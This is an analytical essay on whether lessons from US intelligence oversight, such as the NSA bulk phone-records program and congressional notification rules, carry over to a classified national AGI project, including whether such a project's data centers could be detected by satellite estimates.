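# Disanalogies between intelligence agencies and a classified national AGI project

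## What a classified AGI project would be, and how secret agencies are overseen

A classified national AGI project is a government-directed program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) while keeping the program's existence, capabilities or conduct secret by law. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at essentially all cognitive work. The United States has announced no such program, but since 2024 a former AI researcher, a commission that advises Congress and an AI security firm have each described one. People predicting how it would behave tend to reason from existing US secret programs, especially the surveillance of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the foreign operations of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

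The comparison has some merit because Congress, the courts and the executive branch have spent half a century working out how outsiders can check secret programs. But an AGI project would differ from an intelligence agency in ways that could make some of that experience useless. A disanalogy is a difference that affects whether a lesson from one case holds in the other.

### Who directs it, who does the work, and what is secret

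The phrase "national AGI project" covers arrangements that have little in common. It could mean a laboratory staffed by civil servants, or a contract under which several companies merge their research teams and take orders from the Pentagon. It helps to distinguish such arrangements by who directs the work, who does it, and what is secret by law.

Whoever directs the project decides which models to train, when to stop, and who may use the result. The director could be the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the Department of Energy (which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories), an intelligence agency, or a White House office. The choice matters because it affects which overseers the project would have. An overseer is anyone with legal authority to review a program from outside its chain of command, such as a congressional committee, a court,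 or an inspector general. American law assigns overseers by department and by type of activity. For example, the committees that supervise the CIA are different from the ones that supervise the nuclear laboratories.

The people who do the work do not have to be government employees. A company could train a model to government order, just as defense contractors build stealth aircraft. Buying a model that a company developed for its own reasons does not meet the definition, even if the purchase is secret.

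A government can keep secret an agency's existence, its capabilities, or its conduct. Secrecy about existence is the deepest. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, began work in 1961, but the government did not admit that it existed until 1992. Since then the government has kept the agency's capabilities secret, including how sharp its best pictures are, though anyone can look up its headquarters. Secrecy about conduct covers what an agency does with capabilities that outsiders know or assume it has. Before 2013, few experts doubted that the NSA could collect telephone records in bulk, but the government kept secret that the agency was collecting the records of millions of Americans, under a reading of the law that the public had never seen.

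An AGI project's name, director and budget could be public while the government hid how capable its newest model was, what had gone wrong in testing, or what work the model was doing for the military. If the project's existence were secret, all of that would be hidden too. It also matters who is kept from knowing, because eight members of Congress may know of a program while the other 527 do not.

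### The proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that spring, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security implications of trade with China, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among its annual recommendations. In April 2025 *America's Superintelligence Project*, by the founders of the firm Gladstone AI (Harris and Harris, 2025), examined how such a project could succeed or fail. It drew on a year of work and interviews with over 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers.

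Private companies have a large role in all of these plans. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could become military employees but does not expect it. He sketches a joint venture of cloud providers, AI labs and government, which would deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give the program's orders the highest defense priority, ahead of other customers' orders. Harris and Harris leave the project's form open, from research contracts to outright nationalization, but think it needs a new data center designed for security from the start.

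Aschenbrenner admits that having private companies build AGI itself, as they would in his project, would be odd by the standards of other weapons of mass destruction. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one.

None of the three proposals calls for keeping the program's existence secret. The Commission made its recommendation publicly to Congress, which would have to fund the program. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and he suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. In a footnote, he warns against repeating the Manhattan Project, writing that neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about it. That is roughly right, though the War Department briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944 to secure funding, and Vice President Henry Wallace had helped set policy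 for the bomb from 1941. Wallace's successor as vice president, Harry Truman, learned the details only on becoming president.

Aschenbrenner wants to keep the project's algorithms and model weights secret. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy them. Harris and Harris would also keep some of the project's actions secret. They want it to join, from the beginning, in an offensive effort to disrupt similar projects in rival countries, and to develop what they call AI-powered denial capabilities, which they describe in a passage blacked out in the public version. Such a project would be acting against foreign governments while still building its own model, which would have legal consequences under the rules on covert action.

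The proposals contain little detail about oversight. Harris and Harris write that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this" and ask for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. As part of his case for centralizing the work, Aschenbrenner argues that constitutions, courts and military norms have restrained governments for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. Others dispute this argument. It is weaker for a secret project than for an open one, because judges and legislators can only restrain what they know about. Oversight would therefore depend a good deal on how many of them had access to the project. Aschenbrenner concedes in Situational Awareness that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks on the project would be.

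### What the public record shows in December 2026

White House documents and press reports up to December 2026 show no acknowledged government program to build AGI. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a program whose existence was secret would leave the same public record. The documents and reports do show the government drawing closer to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

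On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems much smarter than humans, but in federal documents written after the order, the term can refer to a chatbot. A federal budget line for super intelligence is therefore not evidence that anyone is trying to build a system much smarter than humans.

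The Super Intelligence Force is a policy task force, though its name and chair could lead readers to mistake it for the project Aschenbrenner predicted. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026 to coordinate the federal effort on AI, and its members report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, who chairs it, oversees the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office.

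At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its leaders, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*), and none of this work involves training a model.

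Some of what a secret project would need is nonetheless being put in place elsewhere in the government. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says he told agencies to adopt the most advanced models from several vendors quickly, and to drive the construction of high-security computing facilities that can run future AI systems at scale. He also ordered that no company may disable or modify a system the military depends on without prior approval. A month earlier the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. In all of this the government is only buying and hosting commercial models. But a secure facility with the AI chips to run large models can often train them too, and an outsider would struggle to tell which it was doing.

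The Genesis Mission, which Trump established by executive order in November 2025, is the acknowledged effort closest to a national AGI project. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes it as a national effort to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. That stated purpose is different from building AGI, though the two could share machines and staff.

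Secrecy has gone furthest in the testing of commercial models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives parts of the government early access to models if their developers agree. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, with others, draw up classified benchmarks of how well a model can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Under the order, this section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

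The order gave officials 60 days to design the scheme, and they met the deadline. Constantin (2026) reported on August 3, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The government classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself, which it declined to publish, so part of this secrecy rests on official discretion rather than classification. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said, without naming the participating companies, that the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

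Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government quickly released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance redacted. The pages revealed little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel said in mid-September that it would keep litigating and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases. Marcus calls the framework regulation that decides which models can be released. That goes further than the order, which makes participation voluntary, but how voluntary it is in practice depends on the framework's text, which outsiders cannot read.

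The public knows that the testing scheme exists, roughly who runs it and what it is for, but not its criteria, its results or the full list of participants. The public also does not know whether there is any program to train an AGI under government direction.

### How intelligence oversight works

Congress built most of the present oversight system after investigations in the mid-1970s exposed abuses by the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. Each chamber has an intelligence committee whose members and cleared staff may see classified material. The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and to ensure that they learn promptly of any illegal ones. The act also states that the president does not need the committees' approval to begin an activity.

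The act lists a couple of things that "intelligence activity" includes but does not otherwise define the term. The duty to inform the intelligence committees would plainly apply if the CIA trained an AGI to analyze intercepted messages. But if the Energy Department trained the same system for scientific research, those committees might have no right to be told about it, and oversight would fall to the committees that handle energy and defense.

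The strictest rules apply to covert action, which is activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role becoming apparent. The president must first sign a finding, a document stating that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part, and it cannot authorize a breach of the Constitution or any statute. In an emergency the president may decide orally, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve action already taken. Congress added that rule in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan signed a finding to retroactively approve an arms shipment to Iran.

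The statute normally requires the president to report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the report to eight people, known as the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction. The other committee members are supposed to be told that a restricted finding exists and given a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either give all members of both committees access to the finding or restate the reasons for restricting it.

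The third route lets the president act without telling anyone in Congress beforehand. The president must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The law doesn't set a number of days. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush told the Senate committee that he expected to delay notice by only a few days, but he asserted a constitutional power to take longer.

Building a model on American soil is not covert action, because it does not in itself influence anything abroad. Using the model to sabotage a foreign laboratory could be. But even sabotage might not require a presidential finding, because the definition of covert action excludes traditional counterintelligence and traditional military activities. In 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities. If the Pentagon's cyber forces carried out the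 sabotage, they would not need a finding. The Secretary of Defense would have to notify the armed services committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. The offensive work that Harris and Harris have in mind could therefore fall under either set of rules, depending on which agency did it.

**Special access programs.** The development work would more likely take place in a special access program, a classified program with stricter entry rules than its classification level normally requires. Even someone with a top secret clearance needs separate approval to enter one. The Pentagon's categories for these programs match the degrees of secrecy described above. The government admits that an acknowledged program exists but hides its details, while an unacknowledged program's existence is also secret.

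Title 10 of the US Code sets the rules for the Defense Department. The secretary must report on all special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees by March 1 each year, with a description and cost figures for each, and must justify new programs by February 1. A program ordinarily can't start until 30 days after those committees are notified. But the secretary can waive the reporting of particular information if it would harm national security, and then only the chair and senior minority member of each committee receive that information. A similar statute covers the nuclear weapons agency inside the Energy Department. A dozen or so legislators might therefore be the only people outside the executive branch with a right to know about a waived program, and few of them could bring in staff who understand machine learning.

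**The surveillance court.** Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. Its eleven members are federal district judges whom the chief justice selects for terms of up to seven years. To conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must normally show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency, the attorney general can let surveillance begin immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. The hearings are closed and usually only the government appears, although since 2015 the judges have been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances when a case raises a new question of law. Since 2008, the court has also reviewed each year the procedures for collecting foreigners' communications without individual warrants.

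This is the only court that routinely deals with secret programs, and its jurisdiction covers only surveillance, so it would never review the training of a model. An AGI project might come before it indirectly, for instance if the FBI wanted to tap the phone of a researcher it suspected of spying for China.

**Inspectors general** audit and investigate agencies from within but report to Congress as well as to the agency head. Congress created an independent inspector general for the CIA in 1989 and another for the whole intelligence community in 2010. Employees can bring the community's inspector general an "urgent concern", the legal term for the most serious kind of complaint. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

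The inspector general's independence has limits. The director can halt an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must send the committees the reasons within seven days. The president can dismiss an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general at once, including those for Defense and Energy, without that notice. A federal judge ruled later that year that the dismissals broke the law, but did not order the government to reinstate anyone.

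**Classified budgets.** Intelligence agencies may spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, unless they first notify the relevant committees that they are moving funds from one purpose to another. The amounts for individual programs appear in classified documents that members of Congress can read under secure conditions, while the public sees only totals. Within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, the Director of National Intelligence discloses how much Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program ($76.5 billion for 2024). The Pentagon publishes a separate figure for military intelligence. A 1949 law also lets the CIA director account for confidential spending with a signed certificate instead of receipts.

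The published total for intelligence spending would include an AGI project inside the CIA or the NSA without listing it separately, and would exclude one inside the Energy Department. If companies paid for the computing power themselves, Congress would have no appropriation to examine.

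## The lessons drawn from intelligence history, and how to test whether they carry over

Investigations of American secret programs since the 1970s support four broad lessons. Overseers get most of their information about a program from the people running it (the dependence lesson). Secrecy and powers granted for one purpose spread to other purposes and outlast the original one (the drift lesson). Serious abuses eventually become public, usually through insiders and the press (the disclosure lesson). Law, courts and budgets can then stop the abuses and repair part of the damage (the correction lesson).

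Each lesson describes what happened under particular circumstances. Whether it would hold for a classified AGI project depends on whether those circumstances would exist there too.

### Where the lessons come from

The people who run a secret program decide who gets access to it, write the briefings and keep the records. In most of government, people harmed by officials can expose what was done to them by complaining, suing or calling a journalist. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, thought the absence of such complaints set the agencies' abuses apart from earlier ones. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), compared them with the mass arrests of radicals in 1920 and the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, which the government carried out openly and the victims could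 challenge in court. People whose letters the CIA had opened did not know there was anything to challenge.

The committee also found that agencies had hidden improper activities from officials they had a duty to inform, and that Congress had seldom asked how its money was spent. So outsiders depended on the agencies because they lacked their own source of information and made little use of the powers they had.

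The committee found throughout its investigation that intelligence activities tended "to expand beyond their initial scope". It attributed this partly to the nature of the work, because collecting information creates a demand for more, and an agency with a file on someone is under strong pressure to use it. Vague mandates also contributed, since no law defined "subversive". The FBI investigated the civil rights organization NAACP for more than 25 years over possible communist ties, although a report in the first year had said that the group tended to steer clear of communists. One witness, who had coordinated a 1970 attempt to widen domestic spying, described how agents could start with bombers, move on to people with picket signs, and end up with anyone whose bumper sticker backed the wrong candidate. Turning an existing tool on a new target takes little effort, and secrecy keeps the people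 who would object out of the decision.

Disclosure happens because secret programs need staff, and some of the staff come to think that the program is wrong. In the United States, they can go to newspapers, which the government can rarely stop from publishing. *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) recounts how a newspaper exposé helped bring about the Church Committee. But abuses that stayed secret are missing from the record, which skews the evidence for this lesson and means that nobody knows what share of abuses come out.

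Correction worked because the agencies depended on others for things such as money from Congress and legal approval from the Justice Department. The harm also built up slowly enough that stopping it late was still worthwhile. *Curtailment of the National Security State* argues that the reforms of the 1970s changed surveillance from routine and illegal to exceptional, lawful, and subject to real outside oversight. The NSA's conduct after 2001 makes that claim look too optimistic.

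### The NSA's surveillance program, 2001 to 2015

Soon after the attacks of September 11, CIA director George Tenet asked NSA director Michael Hayden whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could not under its existing powers, then worked out what would be useful and technically feasible with greater ones. President George W. Bush signed the first authorization on October 4, 2001. It let the NSA intercept communications into and out of the country without a court order if one party appeared to have links to al-Qaeda, and collect Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom and when but not what they said.

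The White House decided who could know about the program. According to the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), White House officials and Hayden briefed four members of Congress on October 25, the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. They and other NSA officials gave about 17 such briefings before the end of 2005. Only the presiding judge of the surveillance court was told, and not until January 2002. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress had suggested stopping the program. That is a weak endorsement, because the legislators had little to go on besides what he told them. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it, because he could not consult staff or lawyers.

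Even the Justice Department depended on what the White House let it see. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the program's legality on the day he learned of it. A single lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the supporting legal opinions, and his supervisor did not know the program existed. After Yoo left in 2003, his successors found that the opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. Ashcroft later wrote that he had been certifying the program under a "misimpression" of those activities.

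The authorizations lasted about 45 days each, and every renewal came with a memo on the current terrorist threat. The CIA analysts who wrote the first memos did not know what they were for. Tenet's chief of staff added a closing paragraph saying that terrorists had the ability and the intention to strike inside the country again. He recalled first receiving that paragraph from a senior White House official. Staff came to call these documents the "scary memos". The short deadline in principle forced a fresh look at the program several times a year, but the officials who wrote the later memos understood that the president would probably renew it if they identified a threat, and they always had one to identify. No director ever declined to sign. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that an emergency response had over time become more of "a permanent surveillance tool".

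In March 2004 the deputy attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify parts of the program while Ashcroft lay in intensive care. The White House called in the Gang of Eight without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, said the legislators agreed that the program should continue, but three of them later disputed that. Bush renewed it without the department's approval. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, were ready to resign, and on March 17 Bush changed some of the contested activities and stopped others. One of those he stopped, the bulk collection of internet records, resumed that July with the surveillance court's permission.

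The public learned none of this until December 16, 2005, when The New York Times reported the warrantless interceptions. The Times had held the story for a year after the White House asked it not to publish. A Justice Department lawyer, Thomas Tamm, later said he had tipped off the paper. Bush confirmed and defended the interceptions the day after the article appeared.

Congress responded mainly by changing the law to fit the program. The surveillance court took over authorizing the interceptions in January 2007, and the last presidential authorization expired on February 1. According to the inspectors general, a July 2008 law gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than it had under the part of Bush's program that he acknowledged. The 2005 exposure therefore brought the surveillance under a statute and a court but did not reduce it.

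The bulk collection of phone records stayed secret for longer. USA Today described a huge database of calls in May 2006, but the government would not confirm it. That same month, the surveillance court began approving the collection under the Patriot Act. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been breaking the rules for searching the records, partly because nobody at the agency fully understood the system. The court still let the program continue. The public version of the inspectors general's account that year referred only to "Other Intelligence Activities". According to the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG), the government released part of the classified version in 2015, after The New York Times sued for it.

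Some overseers knew about the phone records by then but could not say so. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, who knew of the collection from serving on the intelligence committee, asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, adding "not wittingly". On June 5 The Guardian published a secret court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records.

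After that, other institutions acted within two years. On January 23, 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, found that the program had no valid legal basis, according to Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Bulk Collection Customer Phone Records Unlawful*. A federal appeals court ruled against the program on May 7, 2015. The relevant section of the Patriot Act was due to expire on June 1 unless Congress acted. President Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, and the bulk collection ended on November 29. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to a specific search term.

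The press reported the interceptions a little over four years after they began. It took nearly twelve years to report the collection of phone records with proof, and the collection lasted fourteen. All four lessons fit the case, though disclosure was slow and correction was partial. Correction was still worthwhile because the government could stop the collection and delete old records, and stopping spared people further surveillance.

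### When a difference matters

An argument from analogy infers that because two things are alike in some respects, a further feature of one will also appear in the other. Counting the likenesses is a poor way to judge such an argument, because many of them may have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who in 1785 thought that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and, in several cases, have moons.

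Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set a stricter standard in 1966. She required that the shared features be causally linked to the inferred one in the familiar case, and that the new case not be known to lack any of the essential properties or causes. Paul Bartha revised this in 2010. His test is to explain how the outcome came about in the familiar case, identify the features that explanation relies on, and then check whether the new case lacks any of them. He calls such a gap a critical disanalogy. Bartha's version is more useful here because the same difference between an intelligence agency and an AGI project can be critical to one lesson and irrelevant to another, whereas Hesse treated some properties as essential to a comparison no matter what people want to infer from it.

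So a lesson carries over only if the mechanism behind it would also operate in the AGI project. A difference between intelligence agencies and the project matters if it removes, weakens, strengthens or reverses that mechanism. The encyclopedia gives an example of a difference that strengthens a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now, but the argument is stronger for that period because cold counts against life.

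The most obvious difference between the NSA's program and an AGI project, the equipment, does not affect the dependence lesson. The NSA collected calls and phone records, while an AGI project would run AI chips in a data center and might not do any surveillance. But overseers depended on the NSA because its officials and the White House controlled access, briefings and records, and they could do the same for a training run. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a match in the relations between parts, whether or not the parts themselves are alike. The equipment does still affect which overseers have jurisdiction. The size of the data center may also matter, but that is a separate difference and needs its own test.

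The number of people involved is a difference that does matter. When Hayden received the first authorization, he explained it to 80 or 90 people in a conference room, and the program later drew in FBI agents, government lawyers and phone company employees. Any of them could have talked. If AI models in an AGI project did most of the work that analysts and engineers did at the NSA, and only a few dozen people understood what the project was doing, journalists would have fewer potential sources, which would weaken the disclosure mechanism. Overseers would also have fewer people to question, which would strengthen the dependence mechanism. Correction would suffer too, because fewer abuses would come to light.

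Everything in that example makes oversight harder, but a difference between the agencies and an AGI project could also make it easier. The lessons about dependence and drift are pessimistic, while those about disclosure and correction are reassuring. Overseers are better off than history suggests if a difference weakens the mechanism behind dependence, and worse off if it weakens the mechanism behind disclosure. A difference could even reverse a mechanism. For example, if inspectors had meters on a data center's chips that the project could not tamper with, they might learn of an unauthorized training run before the project's director did. So a list of ways in which AGI is unlike what the agencies handled does not by itself show that oversight would be harder.

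The test is limited because even if a mechanism is absent, and with it the reason for expecting the old result, something else could still produce that result. For example, an AGI project with few employees might still leak because a foreign government broke in and published what it found. The mechanisms are also inferred from a small number of cases that nobody can rerun.

### Whether any analogy can guide policy

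Policymakers often reason less carefully than this. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in 1965 to send troops to fight in Vietnam. They relied heavily on an analogy to the Korean War, in which American forces had prevented a communist takeover of South Korea. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while the weak government in Saigon was fighting an insurgency. Those differences directly affected whether intervention would succeed, so they were critical in Bartha's terms, but the administration kept relying on the analogy. Khong concluded that policymakers tend to choose analogies for superficial similarities and to keep them despite contrary evidence.

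The favorite comparison in AI policy is with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a September 29 essay for the defense publication War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that this comparison is misdirecting policy. She cites the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks people have paid too little attention to how the comparison works for command and control, for safety, and for the Manhattan Project itself. She finds it partly useful for command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions, so much depends on one person in both cases. But unlike a nuclear launch, which kills directly, a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it.

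That objection is strongest for commercial models. A classified project that didn't release its model would have no public users to misuse it, so the danger would come more from what its commanders ordered the model to do. In that respect, such a project is closer to the nuclear case than the companies Gibbons has in mind are.

The historian Adam Tooze has a more general objection, which would apply to intelligence agencies as much as to the bomb. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people who are unsure about the present reach for episodes that ended tolerably. Calling AI a new arms race is comforting because the Cold War arms race did not end in nuclear war, but people meanwhile miss what is new. He points to the money involved, noting that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. If he is right, comparing AGI with wiretapping could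 do harm by making an unfamiliar problem feel manageable.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. She responds to the objection that the two are too different by arguing that policymakers already use the analogy, so it needs examining. She also argues that finding where a comparison fails is informative. For example, many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Critics pointed out that inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software. This helped turn attention to chips, which, like uranium, are physical objects.

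Hatz's reply is partly convincing. An official who has never compared an AGI project with the NSA in any detail may still assume that someone would leak if things went badly wrong, or that Congress could shut the project down. Both assumptions come from the history of the agencies, whether or not the official knows it. Tooze's warning applies to them more than to dependence and drift, because they are comforting. They are also riskier if wrong, because an overseer who wrongly expects a leak may not inspect the project at all, whereas wrongly expecting information to be withheld only wastes some effort on inspections.

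## Whether the data centers, power use and spending could be hidden

The surveillance program that the NSA began in 2001 had almost no physical footprint. Much of its equipment sat in buildings that phone companies already owned, and its cost fitted easily inside a classified budget. An AGI project would probably need warehouse-sized buildings full of chips, as much electricity as a city, and tens of billions of dollars. A common argument is that such a project could not stay secret, because anyone with satellite pictures can find computing sites that large. If that is right, overseers would have a source of information that the project did not control, and the dependence lesson would be much weaker.

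*What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the cooling equipment at the largest sites is hard to miss and that thousands of people from several organizations help to build each one. It calls the analogy with the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" because a project on this scale would be much harder to keep secret. The Manhattan Project is an awkward contrast, though, because it employed more than 100,000 people at sites that everyone nearby could see and still kept its purpose from nearly all of Congress.

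### How much computing a frontier project needs

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that the compute used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Two more years of that growth would bring the largest training run to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

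Companies are building on that scale. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, needs about as much electricity as Seattle, and will cost around $32 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for the power capacity of a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months.

These figures describe the leading companies, and nobody knows how much compute AGI would take. A government lab with a better training method might need less. But a government trying to build AGI first would be unlikely to rely on far fewer chips than those companies have, so the claim that it would need vast sites is reasonable. The claim is weaker if the government only wanted to match what companies had achieved a year or two earlier.

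### How outsiders estimate a site's size

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how the staff build it. They learn of sites from company announcements, news stories and local permits, or by searching satellite pictures of an area. Unlike ordinary warehouses, AI data centers have large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

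Cooling is the best clue to a data center's size, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. It then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Epoch multiplies that by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power, which is the electricity that the computers can use. It divides the IT power by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server to get the number of chips, then multiplies by the chip's speed to get the site's compute.

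An observer cannot tell from a data center's roof which chips are inside. When Epoch has no direct information, it assumes that a site holds the chips its owner was acquiring about three months earlier, according to separate estimates of chip sales and ownership. This works tolerably for Google or Microsoft, but a government program might have no known purchasing history, in which case an observer would have to guess.

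The cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of the values Epoch could check against, but Epoch adjusted the model to fit those same values, so it may be less accurate on a new site. A further analysis suggests that 80% of the estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch's staff once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

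Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). On December 3, 2026, Epoch put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. More than half of the world's AI compute is therefore probably at unlisted sites. Most of it is presumably in ordinary commercial buildings that Epoch hasn't got to yet or considers too small or too old to include. But a secret government site would also be unlisted, and the totals wouldn't distinguish it from the commercial ones.

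Epoch can estimate how much AI compute it has not located only because it also estimates how much manufacturers have sold. An observer who compares the compute sold with the compute located can learn that a large number of chips are unaccounted for, without learning where they are.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) describes a site in Nebraska with three working buildings. Epoch estimates that together they hold 199,000 H100-equivalents, use 237 megawatts of IT power and cost $9.0 billion. Epoch calculates the cost by multiplying the power by $38 billion per gigawatt, a standard figure that covers chips, buildings and land.

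Epoch has checked part of this. Satellite pictures of one Omaha building show seven cooling towers with two fans each. Epoch used the model to estimate their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The check confirms how much heat the towers can remove, which is closer to an upper limit on the computing inside than a measure of it. The site's entry lists only 79 megawatts of IT power per building.

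The estimate of compute depends heavily on which chips are assumed. Epoch lists all three buildings at the same power, but the first at 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened two years later with newer chips, at 111,000. An observer who assumed the third building used the same chips as the first would underestimate its compute by almost two-thirds.

According to the entry, contractors began clearing land in November 2021 and the first building began operating in April 2024, so anyone watching had more than two years' notice before a model could have trained there. The oversight lag for the NSA's phone records program was many years, but for the mere existence of a large new data center it could be negative, because overseers could learn of the site before it opens. The notice can be much shorter than two years, since xAI reportedly built its first Colossus site in Tennessee in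 122 days.

All of this concerns commercial sites, which generate a lot of paperwork. Companies apply to local authorities for air permits, negotiate tax breaks and promote their projects to investors. A federal site might produce less of that, so estimates of its size would depend more on pictures.

### Whether the money would show

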